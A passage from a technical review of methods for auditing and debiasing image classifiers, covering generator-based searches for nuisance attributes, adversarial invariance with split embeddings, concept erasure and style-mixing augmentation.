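| dSprites | Li and Xu | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 37% |

The Hessian Penalty was about as close to the true biased attribute on SmallNORB and closer on dSprites, but it was also closer to the target. Li and Xu conclude that it finds an average of the two attributes. But a direction halfway between two perpendicular ones has a similarity of 0.71 to each, far above the Hessian Penalty's 0.24 and 0.26.

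Chance explains these numbers better, since a random direction in ten dimensions has an average similarity of 0.26 to any fixed direction. By this measure, none of the three methods did better than random guessing at finding the biased attribute.

Li and Xu's method avoids the target because of the penalty. When they removed the penalty on SmallNORB, the similarities rose to 0.25 for the biased attribute and 0.27 for the target, again close to chance. The strength of the bias hardly mattered: the similarity to the biased attribute was 0.23 with 75% of the images skewed and 0.25 with 99%. A search that followed the classifier's bias should have done noticeably better when the bias was stronger.

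The traversal images are more encouraging than the similarity scores. Li and Xu inspected the traversals for one randomly chosen setting from each dataset. On SmallNORB, where the biased attribute was category, a car turned into a plane. On dSprites, where it was shape, a heart turned into an ellipse. The cosine similarities were only 0.13 and 0.05, respectively. Many directions can cross the boundary between cars and planes, so cosine similarity may underrate a direction that shows the right change. But two traversals can't establish how often this happens in the other settings.

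### Faces, cats and towers

For faces, Li and Xu trained gender classifiers on CelebA and on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality portraits, and searched the latent spaces of two StyleGANs. The true biased attribute of these classifiers was unknown, so they substituted whichever of age, smile, glasses and pose changed the classifier's output most.

The average similarity to this substitute was 0.06 for the CelebA classifier and 0.17 for the FFHQ classifier, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for the Hessian Penalty. In these 512-dimensional latent spaces, a random direction scores about 0.035 on average, and about one in six scores 0.06 or more. The 0.17 is the average of 0.28 with one generator, which is the only score clearly better than chance, and 0.06 with the other.

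A low score matters less here, because the search may have found something more influential than the four candidates. Each step along the discovered directions changed the output by 0.11 or 0.12 on average, so the output moved by at least 0.55 in total over the six images of a traversal. The four candidates averaged at most 0.10 per step, and in three of the four settings even the gender direction changed the gender classifier's output by only 0.04 or 0.05.

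Li and Xu explain such large changes on the simpler datasets by saying that the discovered directions are still partly mixed with the target attribute. That doesn't explain the changes for faces, where the similarity to the target was 0.004 or less. The discovered directions may instead combine several unlisted attributes, each with a modest effect, as in the example with size and brightness.

When Li and Xu listed age, glasses, pose and smile as known attributes, the search produced directions that they identified as lighting and as baldness or hair length. The second direction both made men balder and changed the length of women's hair. The lighting direction also changed beards. Beards are strong evidence of gender, so the traversal can't show whether the classifier was responding to the lighting or to the beards.

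They also asked ten people to name the most noticeable change in each traversal, or answer "cannot tell", without telling them which method had produced it. In three of the four face settings, the most common answer for Li and Xu's method was an attribute outside the known list, and in one of these, 68% of the answers were baldness or hair length. In the fourth, the most common answer was age, which the penalty should have excluded. For the Hessian Penalty, the most common answer was pose, a known attribute, in two settings, lighting in one and "cannot tell" in the other. People could often agree on a name for what the search found, but their agreement doesn't establish that the change they named affected the classifier's output.

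For classifiers of objects and scenes, the search found the shade of a cat's fur, the number of beds in a bedroom, the layout of a conference room and whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower. Each generator produced a single class, so Li and Xu didn't need the penalty. Fur shade is a nuisance factor for recognising cats, but the number of beds is a more doubtful case because a bed is good evidence that a room is a bedroom. The search finds attributes that change the classifier's output, and a person still has to judge whether each one is a nuisance factor.

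### Training the generator with the classifier

A search can only find attributes that the generator can produce. *Explaining in Style* (2021) addresses this limit with StylEx, which includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder converts a photograph x into a latent vector, and a StyleGAN2 generator reconstructs the photograph as x′ from that vector with the classifier's output C(x) appended. Besides the usual losses for realism and reconstruction, training minimises KL(C(x′)‖C(x)). The generator therefore has to keep the details that the classifier uses, even if they contribute little to the picture's overall look.

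A procedure called AttFind then searches the generator's individual style values. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it takes pictures classified as cats, raises and lowers each style value separately, and measures the average effect on the "dog" score. It selects the value with the largest effect, sets aside the pictures on which that value alone has a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. AttFind changes one existing value at a time, so it can't build new mixtures as Li and Xu's search can, although a single value may already control several properties.

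The table gives the share of 1,000 images for which changing up to ten of the selected values flipped the classifier's decision.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
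| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator did just as well for faces, but for retinal photographs it produced only healthy eyes. Neither a search of its latent space nor a list of ten factors from it could have found a sign of disease.

The flips alone don't prove that the generator draws the right details. It could also lower the KL loss by adding faint patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. The visible changes are evidence against this, since the leading attributes for leaves and retinas matched known signs of disease. In a user study, participants saw two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two others showed the same attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to describe the leading attribute for perceived age in up to four words, every participant mentioned glasses.

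*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight medical tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of the eye and retina. Clinicians, engineers and social scientists examined the attributes together. Some were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others came from the way people take pictures or present themselves. Underexposure made a classifier more likely to label an X-ray "abnormal", and eye make-up made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin.

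Although make-up doesn't lower haemoglobin, the classifier may have learned it as a sign of sex, since women have lower haemoglobin on average. Lang and colleagues stress that their method generates hypotheses and is not designed to infer causes. Changing one style value can show that the classifier responds to make-up, but not why make-up and haemoglobin are correlated in the data.

### Dermatologists as interpreters

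DeGrave, Cai and colleagues relied on experts more systematically in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that look like it. Two came from smartphone apps, two came from academic work, and one was a smaller imitation of a competition winner.

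They trained a separate generator for each classifier and each type of image (close-ups taken with a dermatoscope and ordinary clinical photographs). Each generator alters a picture so that the classifier gives a requested output. They made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of every original and compared the two. If the generator blurs every picture slightly, both versions are blurred, so nobody mistakes the blur for something the classifier uses. They also changed the training so that it didn't reward the generator for altering properties that don't affect the output. In the earlier method they built on, the discriminator compared each altered picture with real pictures that the classifier scored similarly, which could encourage the generator to copy anything common among them.

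Two dermatologists first rejected pictures with visible artefacts. For the rest, they said which version looked more like melanoma and what differed between the two, without knowing which version the classifier had classified as malignant. Each dermatologist described the differences in their own words for their first 100 pairs. The researchers then grouped the descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still enter new ones. The final set contained 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs, each altered for all five classifiers.

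Darker pigmentation of the growth was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It generally made a melanoma prediction more likely, which is consistent with dermatologists' practice. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the growth, including its hair, texture and brown spots. Some changes had opposite effects on different classifiers. For example, a pinker image made the DeepDerm classifier more likely to label the growth benign and Scanoma more likely to label it malignant.

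The finding about pinkness has the best support because DeGrave and colleagues checked it without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 real dermatoscope images. The classifiers' outputs changed in the directions the counterfactual images had indicated, and the largest change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm. They couldn't test most of the other attributes this way, since no simple formula adds an irregular pigment pattern to a photograph.

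The dermatologists may have missed faint changes that have a large effect on the classifier's output and noticed obvious ones that have little, so how often they named an attribute doesn't measure how much it matters. Some names are also ambiguous. Darker surrounding skin in the "malignant" versions could represent a darker skin tone, weaker light or a different camera setting, and the generator may combine all three. DeGrave and colleagues consider each a concern, but the remedies would differ.

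### What a search can miss or invent

Testing a fixed list of ten factors gives a result for each, including those with no measurable effect. A search for the largest change always returns some direction, even if the classifier has no serious weakness. To judge whether that direction's effect is unusual, one would compare it with the effects of many random directions. Li and Xu compare it only with their baselines and with labelled attributes.

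The search is much less constrained than a list of ten latent variables, so it can find a factor that the list left out or one that spans several of the variables. But it can also exploit the generator's faults. If the pictures become badly distorted in some region of a 512-dimensional space, the classifier's output will probably change there too. A generator's faults can also distort a test of ten fixed factors, as the generated traffic signs suggest, but that test doesn't select factors for having the largest effect on the classifier, as the search does.

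The way a method averages also determines what it misses. Suppose brighter light raises a classifier's output by 0.2 on half the images and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. AttFind averages signed changes, so it gets zero and misses lighting, while Li and Xu's measure averages absolute changes and gets 0.2. However, their search returns only one direction at a time, so finding a second weakness requires adding the first to the known attributes and searching again.

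Later work gives further reasons for caution about generators. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that standard tools for altering a smile, eye colour or hair often change the clothing or background too. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that an altered picture may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's learned model of a normal image or a fault in the optimisation, and that these are hard to tell apart. It therefore uses no generator, and instead builds the changes from the parts of the image identified by causal explanations of the classifier. This removes one source of error but may make the changes harder for people to interpret. *Explaining in Style* uses a generator because small changes that fool a classifier usually mean nothing to a human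 viewer.

Two other medical methods test known attributes instead of searching for unknown ones. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests whether a classifier depends on an attribute chosen in advance, such as self-reported race, by generating each image with a different value of it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) examines the dataset instead of the classifier. For each recorded attribute, it estimates how useful the attribute is for predicting the label and how easily a model can detect it in the image. Both methods link their results to a named attribute, but neither would have found eye make-up unless someone had thought to record it.

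### From a change in output to an error

All these searches look for changes in the classifier's output, while the accuracy gap counts wrong answers. Suppose a classifier with two classes assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.79 and 0.51 to the correct class along a traversal. The mean absolute change between steps is 0.24, yet every answer is right. With probabilities of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.49, the mean change is only 0.015, but the last answer is wrong. If the classifier starts out wrong, a large change may correct it.

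Li and Xu give three reasons to study changes in probability that don't flip the predicted class. A hospital may use a threshold other than 0.5, a search engine may rank pictures by their probabilities, and with many classes a small shift can alter which class comes first. These are good reasons to investigate a large change, but they don't show how many errors it causes.

Counting errors requires the correct label for every image, and changing the attribute may change that label. The classifier calls one version of a skin image "benign" and the other "malignant". If the correct diagnosis is the same for both, the classifier is wrong about one of them. But a growth that is now darker and has more colours may really look like a melanoma, in which case both answers could be right.

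A pink tint doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so the test on real images avoids this problem. A drop of 0.17 in the output makes a correct answer wrong only if the original output was close enough to the threshold. The dermatoscope images already had diagnoses, so DeGrave and colleagues could have calculated accuracy at each tint, but they report only the change in output.

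## Separating task and nuisance information inside the classifier

Paul and Burlina's interventions and Li and Xu's search both depend on a generator, and faults in its images can distort their results. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018) works on the classifier's features instead. It trains a network to encode each image as two embeddings: e_1, which should contain everything that helps predict the label, and e_2, which should contain the rest. The classifier uses only e_1. Training requires class labels but no factor labels. Part of the network reconstructs the image, but the classifier isn't trained or tested on the reconstructions, so they don't have to look realistic.

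### Two embeddings and two adversaries

An encoder turns an image x into e_1 and e_2, and a predictor computes the label from e_1. A decoder rebuilds x from e_2 and a noisy copy of e_1, in which a technique called dropout has set randomly chosen entries to zero. Two adversaries, Dis_1 and Dis_2, try to predict e_2 from e_1 and e_1 from e_2. The encoder, predictor and decoder minimise, and the adversaries maximise,

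α L_pred(y, Pred(e_1)) + β L_dec(x, Dec(ψ(e_1), e_2)) − γ [MSE(e_2, Dis_1(e_1)) + MSE(e_1, Dis_2(e_2))],

where L_pred is the classification loss, L_dec is the reconstruction loss, ψ is the dropout and MSE is the mean squared error. Jaiswal and colleagues found that α = 100, β = 0.1 and γ = 1 worked well on all their datasets.

Suppose the images are traffic signs. The prediction loss keeps the class in e_1, because the predictor receives only e_1, but it doesn't stop e_1 from also containing size and lighting. The reconstruction loss favours storing size and lighting in e_2, because the decoder needs them and its copy of e_1 is noisy. Without the noise, the encoder could store the whole image in e_1 and leave e_2 empty. Even with the noise, it could store size in both embeddings. The adversarial term penalises this duplication, because Dis_1 can use the size in e_1 to predict part of e_2.

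If β is too small, the result is an ordinary classifier. If it is too large, the encoder moves information about the class into e_2 as well. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the study, reports that label accuracy first rose and then fell as β increased from 0.000001 to 1.

Predictions that are reliably wrong are still informative, so maximising the adversaries' error doesn't by itself make the embeddings independent. The extended version therefore replaces the adversaries' targets with random vectors, with entries between −1 and 1, when it updates the encoder. The expected squared error against such an entry is smallest when the adversary outputs 0, so training pushes the encoder towards embeddings for which the adversaries always give the same output.

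Squared error also misses some kinds of dependence. If e_1 = cos θ and e_2 = sin θ for a uniformly random angle θ, e_1 determines e_2 except for its sign. The two possible values of e_2 average to zero, so Dis_1 can't do better than always predicting 0, and neither can Dis_2.

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues is less of an obstacle here than it was for InfoStyleGAN. This method only has to separate information that predicts the label from information that doesn't, and the class labels provide supervision for that separation. The encoder can mix lighting and size within e_2 in any way without affecting the classifier.

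### Faces under different lighting, and chairs

Jaiswal and colleagues report two measures. Label accuracy is the share of test images that the predictor classifies correctly from e_1. For nuisance accuracy, they freeze the encoder, train a new two-layer network to predict a recorded factor from e_1, and measure how often it is correct. Ideally, label accuracy is high and nuisance accuracy is no better than chance. Measuring nuisance accuracy requires factor labels, even though training the classifier doesn't.

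Extended Yale-B contains photographs of 38 people under varying light. The label is the person's identity, and the nuisance is the direction of the light, divided into five groups. The training set has one image of each person in each lighting group, 190 in all. The Chairs dataset has computer renderings of 1,393 chair types from 31 angles, which alternate between the training and test sets. The nuisance is whether the chair faces front, left, right or back.

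The comparison includes four methods that use factor labels in training. NN+MMD penalises differences between the feature distributions of the factor groups, and the Variational Fair Autoencoder adds a similar penalty to a VAE. Controllable Adversarial Invariance is adversarial debiasing with a labelled factor. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) replaces the adversary with a bound on mutual information.

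| Method | Factor labels in training | Faces: identity | Faces: lighting | Chairs: type | Chairs: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | no | 90% | 60% | 67% | 70% |
| NN+MMD | yes | 82% | not reported | 70% | 43% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | yes | 85% | 57% | 72% | 37% |
| Controllable Adversarial Invariance | yes | 89% | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| Moyer and colleagues | yes | 82% | 45% | 67% | 52% |
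| Two embeddings without adversaries | no | 94% | 28% | 69% | 54% |
| Two embeddings with adversaries | no | 95% | 24% | 74% | 34% |

The full method has the highest label accuracy and the lowest nuisance accuracy on both datasets. A network could predict lighting from e_2 with 89% accuracy and chair direction with 73%, so e_2 holds nuisance information as intended. The 2018 version describes the removal of lighting from e_1 as complete, and the 2019 version describes it as nearly complete. The later description is more accurate if the five lighting groups are equally common, because chance accuracy would then be 20%.

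On faces, the method beat the four supervised methods, but so did the plain classifier, so this result means less than it seems. The adversaries also contributed little on faces, since the two embeddings already gave 94% task accuracy and 28% nuisance accuracy without them. Most of the improvement therefore came from the competition between predictor and decoder. On Chairs, the adversaries mattered more, lowering nuisance accuracy from 54% to 34%.

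### Rotated digits and augmented data

In the next experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by −45, −22.5, 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees. They trained on all five angles and also tested at angles not in the training data.

| Method | Label accuracy, trained angles | ±55° | ±65° | Nuisance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 97.4% | 82.6% | 67.4% | 58.6% |
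| Controllable Adversarial Invariance | 95.8% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 38.4% |
| Two embeddings with adversaries | 97.7% | 85.6% | 69.6% | 33.8% |

They argue that excluding a factor from the features should work better on unseen values of that factor than showing the classifier many examples of it. The results support this only weakly. From the trained angles to ±65 degrees, the plain classifier loses 30.0 points of accuracy and the full method loses 28.1. Rotation was much harder to predict from e_1, yet classification accuracy still depended heavily on the angle. Low accuracy at predicting a nuisance factor over its trained values therefore doesn't imply that classification accuracy will vary little over a wider range.

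Jaiswal and colleagues tested the same networks on digits with thinner or thicker strokes, a factor that no method had labels for. With the thickest strokes, the full method scored 60.6%, the plain classifier 53.4% and Controllable Adversarial Invariance 51.9%. They conclude that training against one labelled factor can make a classifier worse on others. This happened with Controllable Adversarial Invariance, which scored below the plain classifier at all four stroke settings, but NN+MMD matched or beat the plain classifier at three and was only 0.2 points behind at the fourth.

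The extended version also combines the method with images from a GAN. This resembles semantic augmentation, except that the images vary arbitrarily rather than along a selected factor. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the training images came from latent vectors two standard deviations from the mean, and an "extreme" test set came from vectors three standard deviations away. For Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters, the distances were one standard deviation for training and two for the extreme test.

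| Training | Clothing: real | Clothing: extreme | Characters: real | Characters: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, real images | 91.8% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 41.4% |
| Plain classifier, real and generated | 92.2% | 87.6% | 72.5% | 53.5% |
| Two embeddings, real and generated | 93.4% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 55.8% |

Adding generated data accounts for nearly all the improvement on the extreme clothing images. But the same GAN made both the training and the test images, as with Paul and Burlina's signs, and augmentation raised accuracy on real clothing by only 0.4 points. Splitting the embeddings added another 1.2 points on real clothing and 1.5 on real characters. Jaiswal and colleagues don't report the split network trained on real images alone, so it is unclear whether those gains required the GAN.

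### Information that remains after the adversary fails

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a factor may remain in the features even when an adversary can no longer predict it. They trained networks on tweets to predict, for example, whether the sentiment was positive, while an adversary tried to predict a demographic attribute of the writer from the same features. For race, they used a proxy based on dialect. The task label and the demographic attribute were both balanced, so guessing either one gives 50% accuracy.

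When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a separate network could predict race from the sentiment features with 64.5% accuracy. With an adversary, the adversary's accuracy fell to about chance (49.0% after 50 passes through the data). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, which had the same architecture and data as the adversary but reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%.

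One reason this can happen is that the adversary has to keep up with a changing encoder. Suppose one feature is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder can swap the signs, and the adversary will be wrong until it learns the new signs. Its accuracy could average 50% over many swaps, even though the feature reveals the group perfectly at every moment. An attacker that trains on a frozen encoder doesn't have this problem.

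For text, Elazar and Goldberg suggest another reason. Rare words typical of one group may receive too few updates for training to remove their signal. Consistent with this, words found only in tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly were rarer than words found only in tweets on which the attackers disagreed.

Stronger adversaries helped only in some settings. For race and sentiment, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the main task. When each sentiment class contained 80% of one group and 20% of the other, the attacker's accuracy was higher with larger adversaries (63.8% to 69.4%) than with the original (60.6%).

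Jaiswal and colleagues measure nuisance accuracy with a network trained after the encoder is finished, so their figures don't depend on the failure of the adversaries used in training. But a lighting accuracy of 24% only shows how well one two-layer network could predict lighting from e_1.

### Replacing the adversary with a bound

An adversary gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between features and factor, so Moyer and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. Let z be the features, x the image and n the nuisance. Because the encoder computes z from x alone, n provides no further information about z once x is known, and so

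I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|n).

The last term equals H(x|n) − H(x|z,n), where H(x|n) is the uncertainty about the image when the nuisance is known. A decoder p that receives both z and n can only overestimate H(x|z,n), which gives

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − H(x|n) − E[ln p(x|z,n)].

H(x|n) is fixed by the data, so training has to reduce the other two terms, which are the information that z keeps about the image and the decoder's error. The decoder receives n as a separate input, so leaving n out of z makes z more compact without harming the reconstruction.

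Suppose an image consists of two independent fair bits, one for the class of a sign and one for its size. If z contains both, I(z;x) = 2 ln 2, H(x|n) = ln 2 and a perfect decoder has no error, so the bound is ln 2, which is exactly the information z has about size. If z contains only the class bit, I(z;x) falls to ln 2, but the decoder still reconstructs the image perfectly using n, so the bound is zero.

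H(x|n) is unknown for real images, so the loss can't be used to tell how close the bound is to zero. Moyer and colleagues therefore also trained attackers, with zero to three hidden layers, to recover the nuisance from the finished features. One test used census records of 45,222 people, with wealth as the task and gender as the nuisance. An attacker recovered gender from their features with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for an adversarial method and 88.2% for the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Always guessing the more common gender gives 67.5%, so a good deal of information about gender remained even with the new bound. They could not reproduce the low attacker accuracy originally published for the adversarial method, and acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

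Their method also did worse than the two embeddings on faces and chairs, and it needs a value of n for every training image. For a discovered factor, those values exist only for generated images, where the program set C_i.

### Tests of erasure from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on removing an attribute from features deals mostly with text, but the same difficulties apply to images. Linear methods remove the directions that let a linear probe predict the attribute, but a non-linear probe may still recover it. Some non-linear methods first map the features into a much larger space and remove the attribute linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that this protects only against linear probes in that space. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced probes to near-random accuracy in some settings, but the attribute became harder to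 recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, which leaves less room for other information.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports the best balance between removing an attribute and keeping task information. Like Moyer and colleagues, Simai and colleagues train a decoder that receives the attribute separately, but they add a direct penalty for statistical dependence between the features and the attribute. On short biographies, a probe trained afterwards predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance level, while another predicted profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator's features gave 56% accuracy for profession, or 61% when it used profession labels in training. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove only the attribute, provided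 the attribute is independent of all other information. Their training isn't guaranteed to reach either condition, and they use gender labels throughout.

An image classifier's features can also retain information that its outputs don't reveal. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods that make a network forget one class of CIFAR-10. After four of these methods, the network classified almost none of that class's images correctly, yet a linear probe on its features identified 70% to 83% of them. A fifth method reduced the probe's accuracy to 46.0%, close to the figure for a network retrained without that class. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so even near the retraining baseline, the features still help a probe recognise the class. Results from a nuisance probe may likewise be better compared with those from a network that never had a reason to learn the factor than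 with random guessing.

A probe also can't show whether the classifier uses what the probe finds. If e_1 has an entry for sign size and the predictor gives that entry a weight of zero, nuisance accuracy is high but size has no effect on the answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect directly. They take images, including birds on land or water backgrounds, and make a second version of each without the original background. One layer at a time, they replace the features at the background's location with those from the second version. If the predicted class scores 5.0 with the original background and 3.0 without it, a replacement that lowers the score from 5.0 to 3.2 removes 1.8/2.0, or 90%, of the background's effect.

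In early layers, the replacement removed most of the effect. In later layers it removed little, because the background's influence had spread to features elsewhere in the image. Removing nuisance information from the features at one location may therefore not stop the classifier from depending on it. The two-embedding design has an advantage in this respect, because the predictor receives only e_1 and no information can bypass it. Wang and Lu's test needs a cue with a known location and a copy of the image without it, so it doesn't suit lighting, which affects the whole image.

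### Removal without a diagnosis

Using two embeddings removes nuisance factors together, without identifying them individually. After training, e_2 may contain any mixture of lighting, size, blur and background, and the method doesn't rank these factors or measure how each affected accuracy. Jaiswal and colleagues could tell that lighting had moved to e_2 only because Extended Yale-B records it. A developer could check whether e_2 predicts the original classifier's mistakes, but would still have to work out which property of the images was responsible. Paul and Burlina's ranking has faults, but it gives developers a candidate factor that they can check on photographs and then address by collecting more data.

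Bulk removal is also incomplete. A factor that changes few pixels contributes little to a pixel-by-pixel reconstruction loss, so training does little to move it out of e_1, however much it affects the classifier. More seriously, the method treats anything that helps to predict the label as relevant, so size stays in e_1 if most small signs in the training data are speed limits. Jaiswal and colleagues recognise that such factors can't be removed without labels for them, and the extended version adds an adversary for a labelled factor. However, forcing independence can discard information that the task needs (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026, *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*).

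## Training on variations from already trained generators

Splitting a classifier's features into two embeddings leaves its training images unchanged, whereas semantic augmentation adds new ones. To make these images, Paul and Burlina first had to train a generator with ten factors built in. Training a large generator this way takes a lot of compute, so other researchers look for directions in an already trained generator and use them to vary the classifier's training images.

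### Principal components of a generator

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis (PCA) to search for directions. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on.

Applying PCA to the random vectors z would be useless, because their distribution is equally wide in every direction. In StyleGAN, however, the mapping network turns each z into a style vector w of 512 numbers, and the cloud of style vectors is wider in some directions than in others. Härkönen and colleagues draw a million vectors z, compute w for each, and apply PCA to the results. To edit an image, they compute

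w′ = w + Vx

and run the rest of the generator on w′. The columns of V are the principal directions, and each entry of x sets how far to move along one of them. The computation takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer and needs no photographs or labels.

BigGAN, which generates pictures of a requested ImageNet class, has no mapping network. Here they apply PCA to the activations of the first linear layer and then carry each direction back to z. If x_j is the coordinate of sample j along a principal direction, they choose the latent direction u that minimises

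Σ ‖u x_j − z_j‖².

The solution is u = Σ x_j z_j / Σ x_j², a weighted sum of the latent vectors that gives the most weight to samples far along the principal direction.

In every generator examined, the first 20 or so components accounted for all the large changes in shape and viewpoint, while later ones changed colours and details. Randomising all but the first eight of a generated cat's 512 coordinates changed its appearance but left its pose roughly the same. When eight randomly chosen directions were fixed instead, almost everything changed.

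The components still mix factors. In a portrait generator, the second component turns the head and changes the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds the style vector into each layer separately, so Härkönen and colleagues could apply this component to only the first three layers, which left a fairly pure rotation. Someone has to find such layer ranges by trying them and looking at the results.

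The coordinates are nearly independent. The mutual information between any two was at most 0.3 bits, while each had an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits. But independent coordinates can still mix factors, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies. For example, if the directions for lighting and size are 45 degrees apart, the first component lies between them and changes both.

Other mixtures come from the generator's training photographs. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, perhaps because advertisements show sports cars that way. A classifier that fails along this direction may therefore be reacting to the road. The direction for wrinkles ages adults but has almost no effect on a child's face. Because its training photographs were all aligned, the portrait generator has no direction that shifts the face sideways and can't be used to test whether a classifier depends on the face's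 position.

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) describes SeFa, a method that needs no samples. If the first layer that receives the latent vector multiplies it by a weight matrix A, a step along a direction n changes that layer's output by An, whatever the starting image. SeFa selects the unit vectors n for which An is longest, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is approximately PCA on the generator's weights rather than on its latent vectors. A large change in the first layer's output may not produce a large or meaningful change in the image.

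Learned methods, such as the Hessian Penalty (one of Li and Xu's baselines), optimise the directions. Voynov and Babenko, also in 2020, trained a set of directions together with a network that compares an image before and after a move along one of them and predicts which one it was. This favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, much as InfoGAN favours factors that a network can predict from the image.

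### AdvMix and the search for the worst style

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2019) introduces AdvMix, a method that varies real training images by changing part of their style. The method is adversarial in that it searches for the most harmful variation. Unlike adversarial debiasing, it has no second network.

AdvMix relies on style mixing, StyleGAN's ability to take the style for some layers from one image and for the remaining layers from another. In a face generator, the coarse layers control properties such as pose, and the fine layers mainly control colours. Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine layers don't affect the correct label. If k is the part of an image's style that they keep and s is the part that they replace, the training objective is

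min over F of E[max over s of L(F(G(k, s)), y)],

where G is the generator, F the classifier, y the label and L the loss. For each image, the inner step finds the replacement style that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains the classifier on the result.

To obtain k, they need a style that reproduces the training photograph. Their program starts from the average style and adjusts it until the generated image matches the photograph in its pixels and in the features another image network computes. Many styles can produce the same image, but some give poor results when mixed. The program therefore also swaps in random fine styles during the adjustment and penalises any style if the resulting images have features far from the photograph's.

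The search then draws a random fine style, mixes it with k, and changes it in small steps that increase the classifier's loss. In the published code, each number in the style can change by at most 0.03, which keeps the style close to one that StyleGAN would normally produce. During training, the search runs from up to five random starting points for each image and keeps a variant that the classifier gets wrong, if it finds one.

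AdvMix gives each variant the label of a photograph. This avoids the wrong labels that semantic augmentation can introduce, as long as k preserves the class, but it requires a generator that can reproduce each training image closely.

### Random against worst-case mixing

Gowal and colleagues compare AdvMix with RandMix, which mixes in one random fine style without searching. Their first tests use coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has a typical colour in the training set, but the colours in the test set are random. Both methods do better than ordinary training and than mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

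The difference between them depends on how often the generator produces each colour. In one experiment with red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, the researchers varied the share of red digits in StyleGAN's training data.

| StyleGAN's training digits | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Colours equally common | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

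Random mixing seldom includes colours that are rare in the generator's output. The search looks for colours the classifier gets wrong, so it finds green and blue even when they are rare. When all colours were common, random mixing was better, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of worst-case training. The advantage of searching was much smaller with a convolutional network, at 98.79% against 97.63% on the most skewed data.

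Unlike RandMix, AdvMix picks from up to five random styles and refines each of them, but the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences. If the generator's colours follow its training data, then in the last row five random styles include a green or blue one only about 0.5% of the time. Either the refinement matters in that row, or a linear classifier needs very few green or blue examples.

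For faces, they trained a small five-layer network on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels and used a StyleGAN pretrained by others. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test photographs, with accuracy on a harder test in brackets. In the harder test, the program searches from up to ten starting points for a misclassified variant of each test image, and counts the image as wrong if it finds one.

| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
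|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% (40.35%) | 90.22% (18.60%) | 83.52% (3.31%) | 78.05% (0.23%) |
| Pixel-level attacks, 4/255 | 95.34% (48.91%) | 91.11% (60.93%) | 81.43% (52.92%) | 76.61% (9.74%) |
| CutMix | 97.18% (32.86%) | 90.88% (15.46%) | 85.67% (1.47%) | 78.50% (0.19%) |
| RandMix | 96.70% (39.41%) | 90.36% (23.51%) | 84.49% (3.19%) | 76.41% (0.42%) |
| AdvMix | 97.56% (84.29%) | 92.29% (74.55%) | 85.65% (69.55%) | 79.47% (47.95%) |

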